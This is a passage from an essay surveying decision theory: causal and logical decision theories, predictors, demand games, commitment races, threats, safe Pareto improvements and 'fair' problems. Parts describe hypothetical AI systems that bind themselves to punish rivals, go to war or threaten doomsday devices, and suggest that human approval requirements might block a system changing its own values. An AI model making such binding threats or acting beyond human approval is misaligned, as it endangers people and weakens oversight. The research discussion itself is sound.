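| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's story assumes that Death can foresee only the tie-break. Schwarz argues that deliberation never settles in this case. A man who remains undecided knows that Death will foresee how he breaks the tie, so anything else looks better. But if he is certain to toss the coin, he expects riding straight to Aleppo to give him the same chance of survival without the fee, so nothing he could do is rational according to CDT.

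Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. Suppose the merchant demands the man's arms in exchange. An EDT agent would still give them up, although a man who is sure he will do so could keep his arms and have the same chance of surviving. Decision theory may have no answer here, or it may need an extra rule for choosing among options that deliberation can't settle on. On the measure Schwarz suggests, tossing the coin is the best of these options.

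A related test is whether a choice is *ratifiable*, meaning that it still has the best expected effects once you know you will make it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but none of the three options in the adversarial offer is. If the buyer knows he will buy one box, he would rather have the other. If he knows he will refuse, he expects both boxes to contain $3 and would rather buy.

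The buyer can pass the test by choosing between the boxes with a coin toss that the seller can't predict. He then has an even chance of getting $3 and gains 50 cents on average. But he only just passes, because, as Gibbard (1992) points out in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, someone who is going to randomise in this way expects to do equally well by taking either option. CDT therefore gives the buyer no reason to toss the coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that he could follow CDT perfectly and break ties alphabetically, which would make him easy to predict.

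The seller can also protect herself by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts a coin toss. Then no option is ratifiable, including the coin toss. If she can instead watch the buyer and remove the money when he reaches for a coin, a CDT agent will avoid the coin because using it would cause her to empty the boxes. He will buy a box without tossing and lose 25 cents on average, as before.

### Can anyone be that predictable?

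Lu doubts that the man in Damascus could rationally believe Ahmed's story. If the man can't tell how he will break the tie, it is unclear how Death could know. Death might look for patterns in the man's past, but the man has never faced this choice. Death might also simulate the man's reasoning, but Lu argues that the simulation would end in the same indecision.

This last argument assumes that Death simulates only the reasoning. Whatever breaks the tie also happens inside the man, so a more complete simulation could include it. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer that is a computer program with no source of randomness. A seller with the source code can run it and see what it buys. A defender of CDT would have to say that no such program can follow CDT, and Oesterheld and Conitzer find that unsatisfactory.

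The seller doesn't need to be very accurate either. By guessing, she would correctly predict the buyer's choice of box half the time, and any improvement on this is enough. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in a box instead of $3. A CDT buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses about 5.5 cents on average. People are at least this predictable in rock-paper-scissors, even when they are trying not to be. By October 2020, one online program had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost.

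Spencer and Wells rule out randomising in their problem, perhaps because the Frustrater can detect and punish it. Neal objects to this kind of rule in a related betting problem. Suppose a player can press a button to switch between two options, and the current option becomes final at an unknown moment. In an unstable problem, a CDT agent will keep changing its mind and pressing the button, so its final choice is effectively random, and a ban on randomising would stop it from following CDT.

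Neal thinks only a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts could predict such a choice. But then the player couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. If they were the simulation, their choice would cause the prediction, and CDT could take that into account. This is a good objection to a near-perfect predictor of an agent that keeps changing its mind, but it doesn't help an agent with a simple tie-breaking habit, which a seller could discover without a simulation.

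More computing power can't always make an agent unpredictable. Gibbard describes two robots playing a Ghanaian game called *ampeh*, in which each player jumps onto one foot. One robot tries to land on the same foot as the other, and the other tries to land on a different one. Each can read the other's program. They can't both predict each other in time, because then one would produce a match and the other would prevent it. So at least one must be too slow to work out what the other will do, even though it can see the whole program. Gibbard concludes that for every program that can't truly randomise, there could be a more powerful one, so no ideally powerful reasoner is possible. A robot with a truly random coin could choose its foot without having to outthink its opponent.

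### Do the losses count against CDT?

Lu argues that even if these predictors are possible, losing to them doesn't show that an agent is irrational. Suppose a goalkeeper has saved 99% of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that sends the kick left or right at random but leaves a small scar on the kicker's hand. If the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements before diving, the kicker should use the gadget. CDT supports this, because using it at the last moment makes those movements useless to the goalkeeper. But if the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget would only leave a scar. Lu thinks people want Ahmed's coin because they confuse these two situations.

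A goalkeeper who has chosen a side before the kick can stop only about half of the random kicks. If he still saves 99% of the others, kickers with scars will score far more often. Lu accepts that CDT agents will do badly against Death but blames the bizarre situation, much as Lewis did when he defended two-boxers.

The defence is less convincing here than in Newcomb's problem. The CDT agent facing the Frustrater could have taken $40, and the buyer could have kept his dollar, whereas a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty could not have chosen a million. Oesterheld and Conitzer emphasise that their buyer loses money voluntarily, which gives anyone who can predict him a reason to make the offer.

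A causal decision theorist can reply that the winners also leave money behind. If the Frustrater predicts that someone will take the envelope, it puts $50 in each box, so that person could have had $10 more by taking a box. Someone who refuses the seller's offer usually walks away from two boxes with $3 in each. This is true, but the predictor would make different predictions about a player who regularly tried to collect the extra money, and that player would usually choose an empty box.

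Policy selection, which saves the hitchhiker, only partly solves the problem if the agent still judges policies by their causal effects. On Monday, the buyer sees that refusing both offers is better than paying 20 cents, so he avoids the certain loss. But the seller has already made her prediction, so a policy of buying a box still looks better to him than a policy of refusing, and he buys one, losing 25 cents on average.

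Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another change that keeps two-boxing. The buyer could consider a range of probabilities, some that make the first box probably empty and others the second, and judge each option by the probabilities least favourable to it. He would then buy neither box. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better whatever the probabilities. The same approach would lead an agent to take the Frustrater's envelope and pay for Ahmed's coin. But the agent would be just as cautious when nobody was trying to predict it. If someone had left $100 in one of two boxes and the agent had no idea which, it would take $40 instead of guessing.

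## Can a clever agent turn itself into the rock?

A player who wants the $9 rock's payoff can also write 9. Yudkowsky has argued that a rational agent should never do worse than a rock, because behaving like a rock is simple and takes little effort. In a passage quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), he makes an exception for opponents who want to punish particular ways of deciding and will accept a loss to do so. An opponent who refuses a copied $9 accepts such a loss by giving up the remaining dollar, so copying the rock works only if the opponent has no good reason to give up that dollar.

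### Natural and manufactured rocks

Suppose a boulder rolls down a hill towards a car. It would have come down whether or not drivers swerve, so the driver should swerve. Now suppose bandits roll boulders at cars because they have learned that drivers swerve. Once a boulder is on its way, swerving is still the safer choice. But the bandits wouldn't roll a boulder at a driver who they knew would keep going.

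*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* draws the same distinction in the demand game. The LDT agent writes 1 against a rock that has always had $9 painted on it, because giving in doesn't produce more such rocks. If a player decides to become a $9 rock after studying the game, or builds a robot that always writes 9, the agent refuses, because giving in would give everyone a reason to do the same. Both then get nothing.

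In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box for anyone who will take only that box, whatever their reasons, so a player who adopts that rule early enough gets the same million as the mechanical claw. The LDT agent in the demand game, however, considers why the player demands $9, and it won't give in to a player who does so in order to win.

Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* prompted a long discussion of what counts as a threat. In Samin's view, LDT agents swerve for a boulder that only physics set in motion, but not for one that somebody sent to make drivers swerve, even if the sender was thinking of drivers in general and knew nothing about LDT. They do pay their rent, because a landlord who evicts a non-payer does so to get a tenant who pays, not just to frighten the current one.

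A player could also send a representative with no power to negotiate. One commenter compares this to customer service staff whose job is to send people away with nothing. Another replies that using a representative makes no difference if the other side knows who sent them.

Hiding a rock's origin is more promising, and players who could do it would have a strong incentive to. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI (artificial superintelligence) can easily solve* (2025) argues that the trick would stop working if it became common, because once most apparently natural rocks were disguised players, opponents would suspect all of them and start refusing.

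### Refusing just often enough

In his online story *planecrash*, Yudkowsky proposed a rule for a player who can't tell where a rock came from. Samin applies it to a $10 pot. If $5 is the fair share and the other player demands a larger sum *D*, the player accepts with a probability just under 5/*D*. The other player then averages just under $5 and would have done better by asking for $5.

In the demand game, accepting a 9 means writing 1, and refusing it means writing something higher, such as 5.

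| Demand | Accept with probability just under | Refuser's average | If the refuser always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 0.833 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 0.714 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 0.625 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 0.556 | $0.55 | $1 |

These probabilities match the predictor accuracies that a human needed in the original demand game. A player following Yudkowsky's rule deliberately falls short of them, as an unreliable predictor might by accident.

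A player who refused every unfair demand would also discourage such demands, but would earn nothing whenever one arrived. One of Samin's readers suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer, so that an offer of $4 out of $10 would be accepted 40% of the time. This also makes a fair offer the other player's best choice, but it means rejecting half of all fair offers, so Yudkowsky's rule wastes much less money. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, opposes harsher retaliation because an unfair offer may be an honest mistake. If someone sincerely believes that they deserve $6, his rule still produces a deal about five times in six.

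Against a natural rock, a player who follows the rule and accepts with probability 0.55 averages $0.55, while one who always accepts gets $1. The player gains nothing in return for the lost 45 cents, because this rock would have demanded $9 anyway.

An agent that refuses loses more in Chicken, where refusing means a crash. In Samin's version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. If a coin decides who swerves, each driver averages 2, which implies that the one who swerves loses 1. Against someone committed to going straight, Samin would swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than with the coin toss. But against a natural rock on the accelerator, a driver who always swerved would lose 1, while one who swerves 97% of the time loses about 4 on average.

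Whether the rule is worth its price depends on how many rocks are natural. Suppose a player meets many opponents, and a share *n* of them are natural $9 rocks. The others would settle for $5 but can turn into convincing $9 rocks at no cost, and they do so if it pays. The player's average earnings are then:

| Player's policy | No natural rocks | *n* = 0.5 | *n* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give in | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
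| Accept $1 with probability 0.55 | $5.00 | $2.78 | $0.77 |
| Never accept less than $5 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| Give in only to natural rocks, if it can tell | $5.00 | $3.00 | $1.20 |

Someone who always gives in earns $1 every time, because every opponent who can become a rock does. Yudkowsky's rule does better unless about 90% of opponents are natural rocks.

A player can exploit the random rule by making a second offer. Suppose they demand $9 and, if refused, propose an equal split. Against someone who accepts the first demand with probability 0.55 and otherwise accepts $5, the player making the offers averages 0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 5 = $7.20. Samin would refuse every offer before the last and use the random rule only for that one. A commenter notes that people also improve their offers for innocent reasons, such as finding that their alternative was worse than they had thought. The commenter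 knows of no strategy that would welcome these offers without also rewarding people who demand too much at first as a tactic.

The rule also requires knowing what the other player stands to gain. Samin advises someone who has no idea not to give in at all. Another reader notes that it would be foolish to apply this advice to every unpleasant demand, giving the example of a bank that repossesses houses when people stop paying their mortgages. A threat, in the relevant sense, is a promise to do something that will leave the threatener worse off than if they had never made the promise. The bank isn't making a threat, because repossessing the houses is in its own interest.

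The rule has been easier to state for particular games than to derive from a general theory. One commenter asked for a version of LDT that implies the rule, and another recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem about a year earlier.

### The race to commit first

A player who can't pass as a natural rock might still get the $9 by committing to demand it before the other player adopts a policy of refusing. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what happens when everyone tries this. His argument is about "consequentialists" in a narrow sense, meaning agents who consider only the expected consequences of their actions and not how the situation arose. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation is at stake.

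When two such agents meet, each wants the other to adapt. An agent that studies its opponent first may find that the opponent has committed to taking $9, and it will then settle for $1. It would have done better to commit to $9 itself before looking.

"Before" here refers to what each agent knows, not to clock time. Suppose one driver throws out her steering wheel on Monday, and the other does the same on Tuesday without having heard. Neither can adapt to the other, so in the relevant sense they committed at the same time. A predictor, however, may give in on Monday to a commitment it foresees its opponent making on Tuesday. Throwing out the wheel can't make a blindfolded opponent swerve, because he won't learn about it in time, but refusing to look is also a way of committing.

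A simple version of the demand game shows how costly the race can be. Each player either insists on $9 or waits to see what the other does. If only one insists, they get $9 and the other gets $1. If both wait, they get $5 each, and if both insist, they get nothing. Let *c* be the probability that the other player insists:

- Insisting earns 9(1 − *c*) on average.
- Waiting earns 5(1 − *c*) + *c*, or 5 − 4*c*.

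Insisting is better whenever *c* is below 0.8. If both players reason this way and have the same expectations, the only stable result is for each to insist 80% of the time. They then get nothing in 64% of games and average $1.80 each, compared with $5 each if both waited.

Players can also end up in conflict without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the two players' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each player the same fraction of the most they could get.

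The two standards often disagree. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $10, but Ann can't take more than $5. The product of their gains is largest at $5 each, so Ann can cite Nash and ask for $5. Ben can cite Kalai–Smorodinsky, which divides gains in proportion to each person's maximum. His maximum is twice Ann's, so he asks for $6.67, which would leave her $3.33. Their demands add up to $11.67, more than the $10 available. If Ann and Ben were still open to argument, they could settle this quickly. In Kokotajlo's story, the two systems commit themselves before they meet, and they end up at war.

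Kokotajlo argues that agents who see this coming may still commit carelessly, because the race pushes them to commit while they still know little. Each gains from being early, even though they would collectively gain from thinking longer. He tells of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she could have made binding commitments. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

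Yudkowsky's rule would remove the incentive to race if everyone followed it. A player who insisted on $9 would average $4.95, which is less than the $5 they would get by waiting.

### Does updatelessness end the race?

Policy selection might also seem to make racing to commit early unnecessary. An updateless agent can always do later what its earlier self would have wanted to commit to, so it can learn about both bargaining solutions before choosing a sensible policy.

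Anthony DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) accepts that this could prevent careless commitments if other agents can verify that the agent is updateless. But an updateless agent also avoids using information that would weaken its bargaining position, and the most damaging information is what the other player demands. If both players ignore each other's demands, they are back in an ordinary simultaneous-move game of Chicken.

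Each agent's choice then depends on its initial beliefs. In the game above, suppose one agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will insist on $9, and the other thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will. Because both figures are below 80%, insisting looks like the best policy to each agent beforehand. Both therefore insist and get nothing.

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes this as a trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns about others can respond well to them, but others can exploit that dependence. No rule for when to allow it suits every agent, because the right choice depends on whom the agent expects to meet.

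Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent needn't fear anything it might learn, because it responds to news in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that this doesn't settle which response the past self should want. Two agents with different initial beliefs may choose incompatible responses, and neither will be wrong by its own standards.

They also disagree about whether greater intelligence will solve the problem. Soto concedes that superintelligent agents will do many things that seem impossible to people. But he compares bargaining to playing Go against a copy of yourself, which doesn't get easier as you improve. Smarter agents will get better both at cooperating and at taking a little more than their share.

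One of Soto's readers proposed a compromise, an agent that is updateless about what it observes but updates on what it calculates. Such an agent would never see thinking as a disadvantage, so it would have no reason to rush. The version of UDT that loses the demand game and takes both boxes in ASP works this way, and the reader accepts that such an agent will miss some gains. Soto objects that other agents may not accept the same restriction. If they can profit by ignoring what they calculate, the agents that use their calculations will give in to them.

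DiGiovanni raises a similar objection to committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. The policy works if nearly everyone adopts it, or if opponents choose their demands in response to it. But a player who adopts it has deliberately stopped responding to the opponent's demands, so they can't be sure the opponent will respond to theirs. The opponent may expect most players to give in to a firm demand, and commit to $9 without checking whether this one will.

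Even a few such players would make this worthwhile. Suppose a share *y* of the population always gives in, and everyone else accepts $1 with probability 0.55. A player who can't tell them apart and demands $9 averages 9*y* + 4.95(1 − *y*). This is more than $5 if *y* is above about 0.012, or roughly one player in eighty. Accepting with probability 0.5 instead would raise the threshold to one in nine, but also reduce what the refuser gets from a natural rock to $0.50. Yudkowsky's "just under" is therefore the right margin only against opponents who know which kind of player they are facing.

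A commenter on Samin's post adds that people who make threats and people who receive them face the same decision, and each would like to be the one who doesn't adapt. Cooperation among potential victims, for example, may break this symmetry in favour of refusing, but other factors favour the threateners. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid most catastrophic conflicts, partly because a fair demand is compatible with more opponents than a greedy one. He objects only to treating this as guaranteed.

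*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* took a more optimistic view in April 2025. Its author argued that the race involves no real time pressure. An agent can think for as long as it likes, as long as it commits before examining the other side's commitment. Two sensible agents would each claim about half of the pie, and the post describes a way to keep a slight overlap from becoming a disaster:

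1. Each side claims 51% of the pie.
2. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%.
3. Each also destroys a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%.

Both end up with 47%, which is 4% short of what each claimed, so each destroys another 2% of the other's share, reducing it from 49% to 47%. Without this additional penalty, an agent could claim 70% at no risk, since it would get 70% against anyone who asked for only 30% and still keep 49% against anyone else.

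Within days, the author found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent following this plan could gain by adding an exception for any opponent who became a rock without knowing about the exception. Yielding to such an opponent saves part of the pie and doesn't encourage others to become rocks, since the opponent couldn't have been counting on the exception. But then becoming a rock without knowing about the exception is a winning move again. The author still thought that the penalties could limit the damage from a small overlap, but no longer thought that agents could easily avoid the race, partly because it may be hard to avoid learning another's commitment by accident.

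The commenter who had warned about disguised rocks offered a different defence, that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one, even though the rock can no longer change. The author came to think this might better explain why races would end fairly. The defence requires the refusal to influence whoever makes that decision, which is difficult if they are a much simpler thinker than the refuser and can't foresee it.

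### Programs that read each other

Some remedies let commitments depend on each other. Suppose two people each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's code. If neither person could do better by submitting a different program, the pair is a *program equilibrium*.

DiGiovanni gives a classic example from the economist Preston McAfee, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate. If one player switches to a program that always defects, both programs defect. With the payoffs used for Gauthier's translucent cooperators (2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection), the switch lowers that player's payoff from 2 to 1. But the arrangement is fragile, since a single extra space in one copy would make both defect.

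FairBot, the proof-searching program that resembles the predictor in one version of ASP, avoids this. Two FairBots cooperate, by a similar argument from Löb's theorem. According to a commenter on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, this works even if the two use different programming languages and one has much more computing power. A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because no sound proof will show that it cooperates. FairBot also defects against a cooperative program whose behaviour is too hard to prove anything about.

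An agent can submit one of these programs without using an unusual decision theory. DiGiovanni points out that a CDT agent can submit a FairBot for ordinary causal reasons, because the other program will read it and respond.

These programs solve the Prisoner's Dilemma because both players want to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In the demand game, the players may want different splits. One person could submit a program that accepts only an equal split, and the other could submit one that accepts only six dollars to four. The programs can read each other perfectly and still reach no deal. A program that demanded 60% but backed down when it met an incompatible demand would avoid the deadlock, but opponents who knew this would demand more.

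### Making conflict less costly

Agents that can't agree on what is fair may still agree to make their disagreements less destructive. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, who devised the adversarial offer, developed the formal theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces it to an idea Oesterheld first proposed in unpublished work in 2016.

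That idea is the *surrogate goal*. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to burn down a warehouse unless the owner pays. The owner pays 90% of the time, and otherwise the warehouse burns. The owner then hands the decision to a program that responds to threats against an empty shed exactly as the owner would respond to threats against the warehouse. The blackmailer can expect the same money for threatening the shed, and if burning it is slightly cheaper, he will threaten the shed instead. The owner pays as often as before, but when the program refuses, the blackmailer burns a worthless shed instead of the warehouse.

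This works only if the program is as likely to pay when the blackmailer threatens the shed as when he threatens the warehouse. If it refused more often because the shed was worthless, the blackmailer would go back to threatening the warehouse. The blackmailer must also believe that the program has this goal, which may be easier to check in code than in a person. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) study how to give such goals to agents built on large language models.

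The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April 2026. It gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before learning that the other has done the same.

*Renegotiation* could reduce the damage. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are deciding whose values to build into a powerful successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each then adds a clause to its program. If both programs have similar clauses and the demands conflict, both agents will try to seize control without using doomsday devices. Neither has to change its demand or accept the other's idea of a fair share. They still fight, but both prefer this fight to the device being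 set off.

The difficulty is that a safer fallback may encourage larger demands, much as insurance can make people less careful. An agent will hesitate to add the clause if it expects others to take advantage. The agenda considers two conditions that could reassure it:

- *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins the arrangement.
- *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not join.

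An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it weren't counting on the fallback, meets only the requirement of participation independence. Researchers have not settled whether that is enough. An agent would also find it hard to prove to a counterpart what it would have demanded in other circumstances. And agents might insist on different safe improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

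DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use these methods by default but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid a system to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human was available. The agenda therefore includes tests of whether current models recommend commitments that would block such improvements later.

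### Delaying commitments

Another proposal makes commitments binding only after a delay. Players publish their commitments in a shared, timestamped register and can withdraw them within the next minute. Only the player who published later may make the decision to withdraw depend on what the other player does.

Suppose Ann publishes a demand for $9 one second into the game, and Ben, who hasn't seen it, does the same a second later. Under ordinary rules, both would get nothing. Here Ben has almost a minute to notice the clash, and he can instruct the register to withdraw his demand if Ann keeps hers. She keeps it, so she gets $9 and he gets $1.

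The players must keep their final decisions secret until the minute is up. Otherwise Ann and Ben would race to announce that they would never withdraw, and the delay would achieve nothing. Ben could also keep his demand in the hope that Ann will withdraw hers, although he now knows that she was first and that only he can make his decision conditional on hers.

The delay preserves the pot but still gives most of it to whoever published first. It also fails if players can bind themselves outside the register, since a driver who really throws out her steering wheel doesn't have to wait.

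## Is the comparison fair, and can any agent be best everywhere?

A player who can't pass as a natural rock may complain that the contest is rigged, because the opponent gives in to the rock but refuses anyone else who writes the same 9. Defenders of logical decision theories use this complaint to dismiss the rock's $9, just as two-boxers have long used a similar complaint to dismiss the one-boxer's million.

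### No agent wins every game

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* argues that the problem isn't peculiar to LDT. Its proof uses the $10 demand game, with 1 as the lowest number a player may write. It makes three assumptions:

1. An agent is rational in a problem only if no other agent would average more in its place.
2. "Play the demand game against this particular opponent" counts as a problem.
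3. By symmetry, an agent averages at most $5 against a copy of itself.

Any agent X playing against a $9 rock either always writes 1 or sometimes writes more, because it can't write less than 1.

| What X does against the $9 rock | Problem to consider | X averages | A better player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes 1 | Playing against X | At most $5 | The $9 rock, with $9 |
| Sometimes writes more | Playing against the $9 rock | Less than $1 | A $1 rock, with $1 |

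In the first case, X meets a copy of itself and can't average more than $5, but the $9 rock would get $9 from the same opponent. In the second case, X gets nothing whenever it refuses, while a rock with $1 painted on it gets $1 every time. Yudkowsky's random rule, which averages 55 cents against the rock, is an example of the second case.

The proof compares a player's earnings with those of other players in the same position, not with its opponent's. One reader pointed out that for any program, someone could build an environment that predicts its output and does it as much harm as possible. The proof doesn't depend on a malicious opponent like that, since the only opponents are a rock and a copy of X.

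The proof doesn't show that rocks are good players in general. A $9 rock gets nothing against another $9 rock, and a $1 rock gets only $1 from someone who would have split the pot equally. Another reader said that calling the rock "more rational" in one game is like calling it rational to buy the winning lottery ticket. The lottery comparison isn't quite right, because anyone can calculate these averages in advance. But to benefit from them, a player would have to know which opponent it would face and be able to become the right rock.

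A third reader doubts that this is possible. If a designer builds a $9 rock because rocks do well against LDT agents, those agents will refuse it often enough to keep its average payoff just below $5. LDT might then do as well as any agent the designer could actually choose.

The proof rules out the hope that an LDT agent would never regret its decision theory because it could always act like whichever agent the environment favoured. An LDT agent facing another LDT agent would earn more if it had always been a natural $9 rock, and no decision it makes can bring that about. The essay's author still thinks LDT is probably the best decision theory. One option the author mentions is to define rationality as following LDT and abandon the idea in Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that rational agents should win. But that would give up the main argument for LDT, which was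 that LDT agents win.

### What counts as a fair problem?

Defenders of LDT usually claim only that it does best in every *fair* problem. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Fair problem class* (2017) defines a problem as fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. For example, a problem that pays $10 to everyone who picks a certain option is fair. It would be unfair if it paid only those who picked that option because it comes first in the alphabet, since someone who made the same choice for the money would get nothing.

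By this definition, playing against an LDT agent is unfair, since the agent gives in to a natural rock but refuses a player who copies one. The essay's author objects that LDT itself then causes the unfairness, and compares calling LDT the best theory for fair problems to calling a hare the best racer in a tortoise-only race.

The author's argument leads to a more precise result. Suppose that X does at least as well as any other agent in every fair problem:

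1. Playing against the $9 rock is fair, because the rock gives a dollar to anyone who writes 1, whatever their reasons. X must therefore always write 1 against it.
2. The $9 rock then gets $9 from X, while X averages at most $5 against itself.
3. If playing against X were fair, X would not be the best agent in that problem, which contradicts the assumption.

So if any agent is best in every fair problem, a game against that agent is an unfair problem. This limits the value of the claim about LDT, though it doesn't refute it. Someone who recommends LDT to everybody should expect LDT agents to meet each other often, and the claim doesn't cover those games.

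"Play against a copy of yourself" is a different problem from "play against X". It is fair because each player's payoff depends only on the number that it and its copy write. Writing 5 earns $5, writing less earns less, and writing more earns nothing, so the $9 rock gets nothing and an LDT agent probably gets $5. The proof needs "play against X", in which X meets a copy of itself but the rock meets X.

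*Agent simulates predictor* is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on what the player decides, not on how. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* raises doubts about whether this defence works when the predictor is weak. Suppose one program takes one box immediately, and another does so after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. If the predictor fills the box only when it can establish that the player will take one box, the first program gets a million and the second gets nothing. They make the same choice, so the difference in payoff must come from how they reach it.

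The charge of unfairness is weaker for the agent in the earlier proofs, because that agent takes both boxes and the predictor correctly foresees this. Excluding the problem as unfair would also exclude many realistic problems, since real predictors have limited computing power. Even when a problem is unfair, an agent can sometimes win it, for instance by deciding to take one box early enough for the predictor to notice.

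### Simulating one theory to fill the boxes

One can easily invent a problem that is plainly unfair to a particular theory. In one example from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the player follows timeless decision theory (TDT), and otherwise puts a million in it. A TDT agent can't get the million whatever it does. The post then describes two problems that seem fair but in which TDT agents still do worse than other agents.

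In the first problem, the predictor announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Without examining the real player, it put $1,000 in one box either way, and $1,000,000 in the other if the simulated agent took only that other box.

A TDT agent sees that the simulated agent's decision must match its own, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent took one box and that the million is therefore there, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the predictor raised the smaller sum to almost a million, the other agents would earn nearly twice as much as the TDT agent.

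The second problem has ten boxes, and the player may take only one. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent many times and put $1,000,000 in the box that the agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. A TDT agent therefore has at most a 10% chance of winning, which it gets by choosing each box with equal probability. All ten boxes are then tied, so the million is in box 1, and any non-TDT player who works this out can take it. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's best chance would fall to 1%.

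Both problems appear to meet the definition of fairness, because the contents of the boxes are the same for every player and the payoff depends only on which boxes the player takes. Some commenters replied that the players don't have the same information. Everyone except the TDT agent knows they are not the simulated agent, so they can take the extra money without affecting what the predictor found. The TDT agent lacks this information because of the theory it follows, not because of anything it chooses.

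Suppose Alice and Bob are identical TDT programs, except that each contains a comment with its name, and the predictor reveals that it simulated Alice's exact code. Alice must take one box. Bob can see that he isn't the simulated program, so he takes both and gets $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than he would get without the irrelevant difference in comments.

This trick has two weaknesses. The predictor could reveal only that it simulated some TDT agent, and then Bob couldn't rule out that he was the one simulated. And if programs treated their choices as independent because of any small difference between them, Alice and Bob might stop cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One commenter answers the second worry by arguing that Alice and Bob are in matching situations in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the box problem. In the first, each faces a near-copy of itself, so they should cooperate.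 In the second, the simulated Alice faces her own exact code and Bob doesn't. But a predictor could simulate Bob's exact code instead, and then he would miss out.

#### Simulating either theory

Another commenter describes a version that treats TDT and CDT alike. The predictor tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads or a TDT agent if it lands tails. It fills the large box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The CDT agent takes both boxes, so the large box is empty after heads. The TDT agent takes one, so it is full after tails. The averages are:

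- TDT player: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- CDT player: 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000

(The comment gives $500,500 for CDT, but a player who takes both boxes gets the extra $1,000 whichever way the coin lands.)

CDT players earn more, although the predictor is equally likely to simulate either theory. It would be a mistake for TDT agents to copy them, however, as a table of averages shows:

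| | Other theory takes one box | Other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Own theory takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| **Own theory takes both** | $501,000 | $1,000 |

The followers of either theory earn $499,000 more if their theory prescribes taking one box rather than two, whatever the other theory prescribes. TDT agents are therefore doing as well as they can, and CDT agents would nearly double their earnings if CDT prescribed taking one box. CDT agents still earn $1,000 more than TDT agents because they gain from TDT's prescription, while TDT agents lose from CDT's. No TDT agent here can both do as well as possible and earn more than every other agent.

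In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a less artificial case of the same kind. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He believes that his father followed FDT and faced the same decision. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under FDT he should therefore have children. A son who followed CDT would benefit from his father's choice without making the same sacrifice.

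A commenter replied that the story is inconsistent if every father in the line reasoned the same way and had to choose exactly as his son does. Schwarz answered that he meant the match to be likely, not guaranteed. His example suggests that agents can benefit from someone else following FDT even when nobody has set out to test decision theories.

### A predictor that studies every player

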